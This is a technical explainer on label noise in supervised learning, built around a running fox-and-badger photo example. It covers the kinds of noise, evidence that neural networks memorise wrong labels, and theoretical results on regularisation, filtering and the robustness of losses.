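# Regularisation and filtering as defences against label noise

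## What are label noise, regularisation and filtering?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the name of the animal in it. Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset whose inputs are sound. It comes from hurried or inexpert annotators and from automatic labelling rules that make mistakes. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, trace its study to a 1966 paper by Lachenbruch on a simple two-class statistical method. Label noise matters more for today's models because many are flexible enough to memorise wrong labels. One defence is regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages complicated fits. Another is filtering, which removes examples that look mislabelled.

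Suppose a wildlife charity has 50,000 night photographs that volunteers have labelled as foxes or badgers. A spot check suggests that one label in five is wrong, or about 10,000 in total, but nobody knows which. The charity has a month to build a classifier. It could spend that time tuning the model, trying stronger and weaker regularisation until the results stop improving, or it could look for the wrong labels and remove them. Tuning alone might be enough because right labels outnumber wrong ones four to one. If regularisation stops the model from fitting individual photographs, the model has to follow the majority, and most of the errors do little harm. How far this argument holds depends partly on how the errors arose.

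### Three patterns of error

The noise rate ρ is the share of examples whose given label is wrong, which is 0.2 here. Datasets with the same noise rate can have very different patterns of wrong labels.

Symmetric noise affects every example with the same probability, whatever its input or class. The charity's labels would have symmetric noise if a software fault had swapped one in five at random. Real annotators seldom err so evenly, but researchers often create symmetric noise to study its effects, by corrupting a known share of correct labels. The noise rate they state can be higher than the share of labels that are wrong. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common method that redraws each label with probability p, choosing at random from all C classes. Some redrawn labels are still correct, so only (C − 1)p/C of the labels end up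 wrong. With ten classes and p = 20%, the true noise rate is 18%.

In class-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends only on the true class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog, which annotators are more likely to label a cat than a fish. The errors in RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, come close to this pattern. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had people review every label and found errors in 1.5% of the documents labelled as resumes and 31.3% of those labelled as letters. Of the supposed letters that they moved to another category, 84% were memos, so memos were much more likely to be mislabelled as letters than as resumes.

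In instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends on the input itself. One photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is labelled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, a snake that looks nearly identical to anyone but an expert. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, confirmed the error by tracing the picture to a biologist in Utah. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. The odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on other pairs. In their fitted model, a typical annotator's chance of departing from the consensus rises from roughly 6% to roughly 35% when a pair is ambiguous. Some of this effect is built into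 the definition, though, because Chew and colleagues inferred ambiguity from the annotations themselves.

### What symmetric noise does to the odds

With two classes, the effect of symmetric noise fits in one line of algebra. Call foxes the positive class, and let η be the true probability that a photograph with given features shows a fox. A "fox" label can come about in two ways. Either the animal is a fox and the label survived, which has probability η(1 − ρ), or it is a badger and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − η)ρ. The probability of observing the label "fox" is the sum:

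η(1 − ρ) + (1 − η)ρ = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, use this formula for noise rates below one half. To see which class is likelier among the observed labels, subtract one half from the right-hand side and rearrange, which gives (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½). As long as ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, and the result has the same sign as η − ½. So the class that was likelier before the noise is still likelier after it. At ρ = ½ every observed probability equals one half and the labels carry no information. Beyond that point the likelier class reverses.

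For the charity, a photograph with a 90% chance of showing a fox has a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 74% chance of carrying the label "fox". The labels still favour the right answer, but the margin over 50% is only 60% of its former size. The sample needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse square of its size, so a close call requires nearly three times as many photographs as it would with clean labels. The formula also describes label frequencies over many similar inputs, whereas a model is trained on only a finite sample of them, and a model that reproduces every training label will reproduce the wrong ones too.

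Symmetric noise is easier to tolerate when there are more classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) extends the two-class result and shows that the order of the class probabilities does not change below a threshold noise rate. If errors spread evenly over the other classes, the threshold for K classes is (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten, because the true class remains more common among the labels than any other class until the noise reaches that rate.

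The guarantee fails when the error rates are unequal. Suppose the volunteers label 40% of foxes as badgers but never label a badger as a fox. With equal numbers of the two animals, one label in five is again wrong. A photograph with a 70% chance of showing a fox gets the label "fox" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so its likelier label is "badger" even though it probably shows a fox. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed that the dividing line moves from one half to (½ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the error rates of the positive and the negative class. Here that is 83%. Every photograph whose chance of showing a fox lies between 50% and 83% therefore falls on the wrong side of the line, and more labels from the same volunteers only make the wrong answer look more certain.

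### When the input does not settle the class

For many inputs, a label is wrong if it differs from the one true class. But a blurred photograph may be compatible with both animals, and then we can only give the probability of each. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, consider an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%. If an example of this input carries the rarer label, it is unclear whether to call it mislabelled, because the label may be correct for that example. They adopt the convention that a label is wrong when its true probability given the input falls below a chosen threshold, but warn that this suits some purposes badly, such as predicting well for underrepresented cases.

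The formula above shows why we cannot resolve this from the labels alone. Suppose 74% of a large group of similar photographs carry the label "fox". The pictures might be 90% foxes with one label in five flipped, or they might be 74% foxes with every label correct. Both cases produce the same data, so choosing between them takes outside knowledge, such as a check by someone who saw the animal.

Annotators disagree for several reasons, which call for different remedies. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reserve "error" for cases where an annotator did not follow the instructions. They distinguish it from ambiguity, where the instructions are too vague to fix the label, and impossibility, where the data hold too little information. Other labels are subjective and depend on the annotator's values or opinions. Retraining annotators may reduce errors, but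 it does not help when a picture is too dark to read. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors, which are labels given for invalid reasons, from human label variation, which is different labels that are all valid. The sentence pairs studied by Chew and colleagues suggest that such variation is real. When the annotators later reviewed their own labels, they rejected them less often on the ambiguous pairs than on the others, and mostly did not consider their departures from the consensus to be mistakes.

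### Ways to regularise

A model's capacity is how complicated a set of labels it can fit. A model that can only draw one straight boundary between foxes and badgers has little capacity, while a large neural network has a lot. A model with enough capacity can memorise, meaning it can fit an example's label even though nothing in the other examples supports that label. Regularisation makes memorising harder by limiting capacity or by steering training away from using it.

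A weight penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Large weights let a small change in the input change the prediction a lot, so the penalty favours smoother models. It can also be written as a cap on the overall size of the weights, as van Rooyen and colleagues do for linear models. Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted every example, usually when its performance on held-out data stops improving. Augmentation trains on altered copies of the inputs, such as mirrored or cropped photographs with the same label, so that accidental details of a single picture are less useful for fitting its label.

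Whoever trains the model must choose how strongly to apply each method, and tuning means searching for the settings that work best. The methods make all unusual labels harder to fit, including correct ones, because they do not identify which labels are wrong. Too much regularisation leaves a model unable to learn distinctions that the data support.

### Filtering, relabelling and reweighting

Filtering acts on the dataset. A detector scores each example by how far its label can be trusted, and the examples with the lowest scores are discarded before or during training. An ideal filter would remove only the 10,000 wrong labels from the charity's collection, leaving 40,000 good examples. Real filters miss some wrong labels and discard some correct ones. A filter that caught 80% of the wrong labels and also flagged 10% of the right ones would leave 36,000 correct examples and 2,000 incorrect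 ones. The noise rate would drop from 20% to about 5%, but the filter would discard 4,000 correctly labelled photographs. Song and colleagues call the loss of too many correct examples over-cleaning. The loss is worst where examples are scarce. George and colleagues point out that correct examples from thinly covered regions can look just like mislabelled ones, and removing them degrades the model in those regions.

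Relabelling keeps the suspect photograph and replaces its label. Done perfectly, it would give the charity 50,000 good examples instead of 40,000, but a bad correction turns a right label into a wrong one. Reweighting keeps both the photograph and its label but makes doubtful examples count for less in training. Filtering is the extreme case, in which doubtful examples count for nothing. A middle course is to discard only the label and let the model learn from the unlabelled photograph.

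The charity can combine any of these with regularisation. The useful comparison is therefore between a well-tuned model trained on all the data and an equally well-tuned model trained after filtering. If the charity carefully tunes only the filtered model, it cannot tell whether the filtering or the tuning helped.

### Measuring success

Machine learning practitioners divide their data into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the size of the weight penalty or the cut-off of a filter, and keep the test set aside until the end to estimate performance on new inputs. A model's score on its own training labels is a poor measure of that performance when some labels are wrong, because memorising the errors raises the score.

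Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy against correct labels, is the measure that matters in studies of label noise. The charity wants to know which animal is in the picture, not what a careless volunteer would have labelled it. Natarajan and colleagues therefore corrupt the training labels in their experiments but define accuracy "with respect to the clean distribution".

Faulty test labels distort the score predictably if the noise is symmetric and independent of the model's mistakes. By the same derivation as for η, a two-class model with clean accuracy A agrees with the noisy labels at a rate of (1 − 2ρ)A + ρ. At ρ = 0.2, a flawless model scores 80%, and models with clean accuracies of 95% and 90% score 77% and 74%. The better model still scores higher, but by three points instead of five, and in a small sample chance can easily hide the difference. A validation set whose labels are as faulty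 as the training set's can therefore still be good enough for tuning under symmetric noise.

It is a worse guide when errors follow a pattern. The volunteers in the earlier example call 40% of foxes badgers. On the photographs with a 70% chance of showing a fox, a model that always answers "badger" agrees with 58% of the volunteers' labels but is right about only 30% of the animals. Tuning on these labels would favour that model over one that always answers "fox". A clean validation set, with checked labels, avoids this problem but takes expert time to produce.

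### How many labels are wrong in practice

The most thorough recent count is for RVL-CDIP. Seven student volunteers spent about two years on the 400,000 documents, and Larson and Leach put the share of erroneous labels at about 10.5%. That total consists of the 3.8% of documents that belonged in another category, the 5.2% that fitted no category, and the 1.5% that fitted two or more, including the one given. A further 1.0% remained undecided and are not in the total. Only the 3.8% are errors in the simple sense of the fox and badger example.

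Estimates for ImageNet are close to this. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels on its 50,000 validation images were incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from several of the 1,000 classes, and 3.8% showed none. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared these new annotations with an earlier relabelling of the same images and got error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two sets of annotations agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the images, so the uncertainty about which labels are wrong is about as large as the error rate.

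Datasets for simple tasks can have far fewer wrong labels. In the test set of CIFAR-10, which consists of small pictures in ten classes, Guo counts 0.8% of the labels as wrong, judged by the most common of about 50 human votes per image. Song and colleagues cite older reports of 8.0% to 38.5% for real-world datasets. The charity's collection, with one wrong label in five, has about twice the error rate of RVL-CDIP and is well within that older range.

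## How do flexible models come to memorise wrong labels?

Wrong labels in a training set do harm only to the extent that a model fits them. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels show that large neural networks can memorise any labels, but often learn many of the true patterns in the data first.

### Networks that fit random labels

Researchers once usually explained large networks' accuracy on new inputs by saying that the networks' design, or regularisation during training, limited their capacity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing every label in a training set with a random one. A network can fit such labels only by memorising them. They used the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and the 1.28 million of ImageNet, and kept the training settings that had worked for the true labels.

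A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the other networks tested all passed 99%. On new pictures, these networks scored about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on true ones.

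With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, the small Inception network also fitted its training set perfectly, yet it scored 86% on new pictures. So a network that can memorise everything can still learn when the labels make sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result was a puzzle for the older explanation. If training could reach only simple models, a network given random labels should have had a high error on the training set as well as on new data, but its training error was almost zero.

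Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, but their error on new pictures rose steadily towards that of random guessing as the noise increased.

Regularisation made less difference than expected. Adding a weight penalty and randomly cropped copies of the pictures raised the Inception network's score on CIFAR-10 from 86% to 89%. On ImageNet the gain was larger, from 60% to 78%. But a network trained with a weight penalty and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, still fitted 91% of ImageNet's random labels. A weight penalty did stop one smaller network from fitting random labels. These were standard settings, not tuned to resist label noise, so the experiment shows that ordinary regularisation does not prevent memorisation but leaves open whether stronger regularisation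 could.

The paper also proves that a simple network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to turn each input into a different number, then sorts the inputs by that number. Each of the n hidden units outputs zero up to a threshold and rises linearly after it, and each threshold sits just before one of the sorted inputs. Only the first unit is active at the first input, so its slope can be set to give the first label. The second unit's slope then corrects the output at the second input without changing the output at the first, and so on for the remaining inputs. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

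### Patterns before exceptions

A network that can memorise everything might still learn some examples sooner than others. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the data) from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, while with random data the examples differed much less. This suggests that some real examples are easy because they follow patterns that a network reliably picks up within the first epoch.

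In their second experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The boundaries between predicted classes also became more convoluted, which the researchers measured by the share of held-out pictures whose predicted class could be changed by an alteration too small to notice. That share rose sharply as the networks fitted the random labels.

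They also varied the type and strength of regularisation. Dropout was the most effective at limiting the fit to random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. But they trained each network on either real labels or random ones, so the test shows that dropout hinders memorisation in general, but is weaker evidence of its effect when a few wrong labels are mixed with correct ones.

### Why the wrong labels take over

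Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same two phases occur in a model simple enough to follow by hand. In this model, each photograph of a fox or badger would be a point in p-dimensional space, with the foxes in a round cloud centred at v and the badgers in another centred at −v. Only position along the line through the two centres distinguishes the animals, and the rest of a photograph's position is particular to that photograph. The labels have symmetric noise.

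The model is linear, and gradient descent adjusts its weights in small steps. Let yᵢ be 1 if photograph i carries the label "fox" and 0 if it carries "badger", and let pᵢ be the probability of "fox" that the model currently predicts. Each step moves the weights in the direction of

average of (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ is the photograph's position. The gap yᵢ − pᵢ decides how hard each photograph pushes.

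At the start of training, every prediction is near one half, so all photographs push the weights about equally hard. The correctly labelled ones push towards v and the mislabelled ones push the other way. With one label in five wrong, the net push is still towards v, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its strength with clean labels. The quirks of individual photographs mostly average out. The model therefore starts to predict the true animal even on photographs with the wrong label.

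As the model learns to recognise the animals, the correctly labelled photographs influence it less. Suppose it has become 80% confident of the true animal in every photograph. A correctly labelled photograph now has a gap of only 0.2, while a mislabelled one has a gap of 0.8 and pushes four times as hard. Since there are four times as many correct labels, the two groups cancel exactly along v. A model that could move only along v would stop there. It would identify every animal correctly, and its 80% confidence would match the share of labels that are correct.

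But this model can also move in the directions of the quirks, where nothing cancels. Each mislabelled photograph pushes the weights to fit its own quirks, and with enough dimensions the model can fit them all. The theorem covers values of p between (1 − ρ)n and n, where n is the number of examples, which is between 40,000 and 50,000 dimensions for the charity's 50,000 photographs. In that range, the model memorises every wrong label if training continues indefinitely. Before that, in the formal version, its accuracy on the mislabelled examples, judged by their true classes, climbs from about one half to more than 99.99%.

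The theorem requires compact clouds and holds with near certainty only as n and p grow large. It does not cover the final model's accuracy on new photographs. Liu and colleagues have no such proof for deep networks, but the same gap between label and prediction also scales each example's push in those networks. When they flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard deep network first predicted the true class of many mislabelled pictures and later switched to the wrong labels. They then designed a penalty that counteracts this switch.

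More recently, Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, computed how each training example pushes on the last layer of a deep network, and then how widely these pushes spread across different directions. Their measure, the effective rank, is the exponential of −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Here pₖ is the share of the total variation along the k-th direction. If the variation is spread evenly over m directions, the effective rank is m.

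On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the effective rank rose while the networks were memorising and collapsed once they had fitted the wrong labels. Across runs at different noise levels, its peak grew from about 29 with clean labels to 97 with 60% of the labels corrupted. At the peak, between 69% and 96% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the spread were mislabelled, depending on the network and dataset. The pattern also appeared with labels that human annotators had got wrong. The linear model suggests this pattern, since correct examples of a class share directions and wrong labels need separate ones. However, Bathula and Joshi's theory applies to a single moment in training, so it does not predict the rise and fall, which was only observed in the experiments.

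### What memorised labels cost

The harm from memorising wrong labels is easiest to see in the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which does nothing but memorise. It stores the whole training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored example. Suppose foxes and badgers never look alike. With enough photographs, the nearest neighbour of a new fox is another fox, but one time in five that neighbour has the wrong label, and the rule copies it. The rule therefore mislabels about 20% of new animals, however many photographs the charity collects.

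Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, proved this for two classes with symmetric noise. If R* is the error of the best possible classifier and ρ is the noise rate, the rule's error in the limit of unlimited data lies between R* + (1 − 2R*)ρ and 2R* + (1 − 4R*)ρ. When the classes are cleanly separated, R* is zero and both bounds equal ρ. If even the best classifier errs 5% of the time, a noise rate of 20% puts the rule's error between 23% and 26%.

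Taking a vote among more neighbours removes most of the damage from wrong labels. If all the neighbours of a new fox are really foxes and each label is wrong with probability 0.2, a majority vote among five is wrong about 6% of the time, and a vote among 15 about 0.4%. Gao and colleagues proved that the error falls to that of the best classifier if the number of neighbours grows with the dataset but becomes a vanishing fraction of it. Voting works because no single label determines the prediction, even though the stored labels are as faulty as before.

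Deep networks that have fitted every label behave much more like a classifier that copies the single nearest neighbour than like one that takes a vote among several. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10's training set as cats and trained a network until it made no training errors. The network then classified about 30% of new dogs as cats, even though 70% of the training dogs were labelled correctly. It classified the other classes normally.

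In another experiment, the labels said only "animal" or "object", and the researchers changed 30% of the cats to "object". Only 3% of all labels were wrong, but the network misclassified about 30% of new cats, even though the labels had never distinguished cats from other animals. Its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. A low overall noise rate can therefore hide a high error rate in one group. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that this kind of match between training noise and test errors occurs for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, and conjectured that it holds more widely.

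### When fitting every label does little harm

Not every model that fits all its labels becomes less accurate as a result. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by how their error changes as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches that of the best possible classifier, even though the model fits every wrong label. It is catastrophic if the model ends up no better than guessing. It is tempered if the error settles between those two levels, as it does for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule.

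For overfitting to be benign, a model has to fit each wrong label without the label affecting predictions elsewhere. The result is like a smooth curve with a very narrow spike at each mislabelled point. New inputs almost never land on a spike, so the spikes add very little error. This is easiest when there are many more dimensions than examples, because each example then has some directions almost to itself, which the model can use to fit its label. Many proofs of benign overfitting therefore assume that the dimension grows with the number of examples or exceeds it. In practice, a photograph has a fixed number of pixels, so collecting more photographs does not increase the dimension.

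Mallinar and colleagues worked out the effect of a fixed dimension for kernel regression, which predicts a number from the values of similar training examples. The kernel is the function that measures similarity. With a common choice, the Laplace kernel, and no regularisation, fitting noisy values exactly in d dimensions gives a squared error of (1 + 1/d)σ², where σ² is the noise variance and the lowest possible error. The error is therefore twice the minimum in one dimension and 10% above it in ten. The smoother Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically under the same conditions. Adding a fixed penalty makes either kernel benign, but the model then no longer fits the training values exactly. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, which the researchers checked by simulation.

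In experiments, deep networks trained to fit every label showed tempered overfitting. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, their error on clean test labels rose with the noise rate and did not vanish as the training set grew. With large training sets, the error in such classification tasks roughly equalled the noise rate, as it does for a single-nearest-neighbour classifier. Networks whose training stopped at the best moment came close to benign overfitting. On pictures of the house numbers 0 and 1, their error approached zero as the data grew, even with a sizeable share of wrong labels. The same network can therefore be nearly unharmed early in training and clearly harmed later. The datasets were of moderate size, and finding the best moment to stop is a separate problem.

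*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) provides some of the missing theory. In its setting, a "teacher" network produces the true labels, random flips corrupt some of them, and a second network fits the resulting labels exactly. The guarantees are stronger when the flips don't depend on the input.

Model size may also matter. Arpit and colleagues needed larger networks to get the best held-out accuracy on noisy versions of MNIST than on clean data. They suggested that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned. They saw no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

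### What survives inside a network that has memorised

Training on wrong labels can harm a network's predictions more than its internal representations. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained several kinds of network on image datasets with 20% to 100% of the labels redrawn at random. At intervals during training, they tested each hidden layer with a probe, a simple classifier that uses only that layer's output. For each class, the probe finds the main directions in which this output varies across the training examples given that label, including those labelled wrongly. It assigns a new input to the class whose directions lie closest to the layer's output for that input.

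Except where all the labels had been redrawn, the networks' accuracy on new pictures peaked early and then dropped, as Arpit and colleagues had found. The probe's accuracy mostly rose along with the networks', but in the best layers it then fell less and levelled off higher. The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network, but it probably does better because, like a vote among many neighbours, it draws on a whole class at once and gives no single label much influence. In many cases the researchers could also improve a network without further training by using a second, linear probe to rewrite the weights of its last layer.

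Some of the probe's success does not come from anything the network learned, since it scored well above chance even on untrained networks with random weights. At high noise levels, a probe on the untrained early layers of one network did better than that network itself ever did. The comparison also somewhat favours the probe because it uses the best of several layers.

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test, because the right rule is known exactly. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums and replaced up to 80% of those answers with random wrong ones. Networks that solve this task are known to represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in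 each hidden unit of a trained network, the network got nearly every new sum right, even after training with 80% noise.

The network had therefore learned the rule, but the memorised answers were masking it. This filter works only if one already knows what form the rule takes. It could not be used to help a network tell foxes from badgers, for example, because nobody has a comparable description of what distinguishes them. When Liu and Lu instead removed the units that seemed least important, without using knowledge of the rule's form, the improvement was much smaller.

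### When the wrong labels come first

Early in training, the networks in the same arithmetic experiments fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones, which conflicts with the order Arpit and colleagues reported. This happened in small and large networks and with several training algorithms, and the difference was greatest when few answers were wrong.

Liu and Lu trace the memorisation of wrong labels to full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set. Right and wrong labels pull the weights in partly conflicting directions at first, but each step still improves the fit to both. Because there are fewer wrong labels, a step can improve the fit to each of them more than to each right label. Most image networks train on small random batches instead. A step that helps to memorise the wrong labels in one batch does little to memorise those in the next, so Liu and Lu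 expect the effect to weaken or disappear.

They found a similar but brief reversal on MNIST, though the evidence for it is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones after one epoch, which is a single step in full-batch training. Chance is about 10%, so the network was doing worse than chance on the right labels and had not really learned the wrong ones. One epoch later it matched 46% of the right labels and 6% of the wrong ones.

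The arithmetic result is harder to dismiss, though the task probably contributes to it. In the model of Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, averaging the examples of a class is enough to reveal what they have in common. In modular addition, every answer occurs equally often with every first number and every second number, so the average input is the same for all 113 answers. The networks reached 100% accuracy on their training sums long before they did well on new ones. At that early stage they were memorising right and wrong answers alike, with no learned pattern to help them fit the right ones.

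"Patterns first" therefore applies only to tasks in which the examples of a class share something that training can pick up quickly, as photographs of foxes and badgers probably do. The evidence for it is also stronger for small-batch training than for full-batch training. Where the true rule is hard to find, stopping early may leave a model that has not learned the rule or much else, and the order in which it fits the labels may not show which are wrong.

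## Can a regularised learner be proved immune to label noise?

Networks often learn true patterns before they memorise wrong labels, but there are exceptions, and experiments alone cannot establish when it is safe to ignore the errors. Researchers have therefore looked for proofs, mostly for symmetric noise, where the labels still favour the right class. One of the two main kinds of proof shows that a very strong weight penalty makes many standard classifiers immune to symmetric noise. The other shows that a model is immune if it can learn how often each label occurs and has unlimited data. In the first case, "immune" means only that the noise does not make the classifier worse, and the classifier may be poor even with clean labels.

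### Four examples that defeat standard losses

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The label y is +1 for a fox and −1 for a badger, so the margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction matches the label. The margin of a correct prediction is larger the further the score is from zero. Training minimises the average of a loss φ, which assigns a penalty to each margin.

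*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) studies a broad family of losses that are smooth and convex, meaning their curves never bend downwards. Each loss slopes downwards at a margin of zero, never rises, and approaches zero as the margin grows. The family includes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−m) for a margin m, and the exponential loss behind AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm that combines many weak rules in a weighted vote.

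Their dataset has four examples, all with the true label +1: one at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly. Long and Servedio proved that for every loss in the family and every symmetric noise rate between 0 and ½, there is a γ below 1/6 for which training on the noisy labels misclassifies half of the examples, which is no better than guessing. More data would not help, because the proof already uses the average loss over all possible label flips.

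For example, with the logistic loss, a noise rate of 20% and γ = 0.05, minimising the average loss gives weights of about (1.64, 2.60).

| Position | Copies | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score after training on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With one label in five wrong, the logistic loss on a single example is lowest at a score of 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. The example at (1, 0) reaches this score when the first weight is 1.39. The other three examples would need a first weight of about 28 to reach it if the second weight stayed at zero. But the example at (1, 0) would then have a score of about 28, and a loss of about 28 each time its label flipped, so the first weight stays small.

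Increasing the second weight reduces the loss more efficiently. Each unit increase raises the score at (0.05, 0.25) by 0.25 and lowers the two scores at (0.05, −0.05) by only 0.05 each. The average loss keeps falling until those two examples are misclassified. With clean labels, there are no flipped examples to increase the loss when weights are large, and the same training finds a perfect classifier.

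The result depends on the model being a plain linear one. van Rooyen and colleagues point out that the model must also lack a constant term, since adding a constant to every score would solve this dataset by answering "fox" every time. A later reply, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023), attributes the failure to the linear model rather than to the losses or the algorithms. Long and Servedio had already explained why richer models can avoid this failure. A model that could choose each score freely would give every example a score of 1.39 in the worked case, so every flipped label would incur the same loss.

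Linear votes over simple yes-or-no features can still fail badly. Long and Servedio generated 100 datasets of 4,000 examples with 21 such features and flipped 10% of the labels. A majority vote of the features matched every label before the flips. After 100 rounds of boosting, AdaBoost averaged 33% training error, and two variants designed to react less strongly to errors averaged 30% and 27%.

### Early stopping and a cap on the weights

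Both kinds of regularisation that Long and Servedio examined failed, for different reasons. Boosting changes one weight per round, picking the one that reduces the loss fastest. Rotating the four examples around the origin rotates the best-fitting weights with them, so a suitable rotation puts the bad solution on an axis, where only one weight is nonzero. Long and Servedio proved that boosting then reaches this solution in the first round. Every later stopping point gives the same classifier, so early stopping cannot help.

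This proof does not apply to gradient descent, which changes all the weights at once. Its first step from zero is along the average of label times input. For the four examples with γ = 0.05, this average is about (0.29, 0.04) with clean labels, and noise shortens it without changing its direction. Weights in that direction classify all four examples correctly, so gradient descent would succeed here if it stopped after one small step, although boosting fails.

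The other method was an L1 constraint, which caps the sum of the absolute values of the weights at some number C. Long and Servedio used a different dataset for this, with one positive example at (2γ, −γ) and another at (−γ, 2γ). The first counts slightly more than the second. Equal positive weights classify both correctly. But if γ is small enough for a given C, all permitted scores are close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. Raising the score of a correctly classified example then reduces the loss as much as raising the score of a misclassified one. Increasing the first weight reduces the loss slightly more per unit than increasing the second, so the learner puts all of C on the first weight and misclassifies the second example.

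Noise has little to do with this second failure. The noise makes the line less steep but doesn't change which weight is more useful, so a learner with the same cap would make the same mistake on clean labels. A looser cap would fix the mistake, because two weights are enough to give both examples whatever scores they need.

In the theorem, the cap is also fixed first, and the dataset is then chosen to make it fail. Someone tuning a model instead starts with a dataset and looks for a cap that suits it. A tight cap solves the four-example dataset, and a loose one solves the two-example dataset. Long and Servedio acknowledge that a cap chosen from the data might tolerate noise. They suspect that it would not, but do not prove it.

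### A strong L2 penalty turns training into averaging

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. van Rooyen and colleagues showed that a very strong one protects against symmetric noise, and the argument takes only a few lines. The learner minimises

average of φ(y w·x) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ grows, the weights shrink and every score approaches zero. Near zero, the loss is almost equal to its tangent, φ(0) + φ′(0) y w·x. The slope φ′(0) is negative, and we can rescale the loss to make it −1. Leaving out the constant, the learner then minimises

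−w·μ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where μ is the average of yx, the label times the input. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = μ/λ.

The strength of the penalty therefore affects only the length of the weights. They point in the direction of μ, and this direction decides every prediction. The learner has become an averaging classifier. It adds up the foxes' features, subtracts the badgers' and compares each new photograph with the result.

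Under symmetric noise, a label y contributes (1 − ρ)y − ρy = (1 − 2ρ)y on average for every input, so the average of yx becomes (1 − 2ρ)μ. If ρ is below one half, this vector is shorter than μ but points in the same direction, so the classifier makes the same predictions as it would with clean labels. With a finite sample, however, the learner needs more data to do as well as it would without noise.

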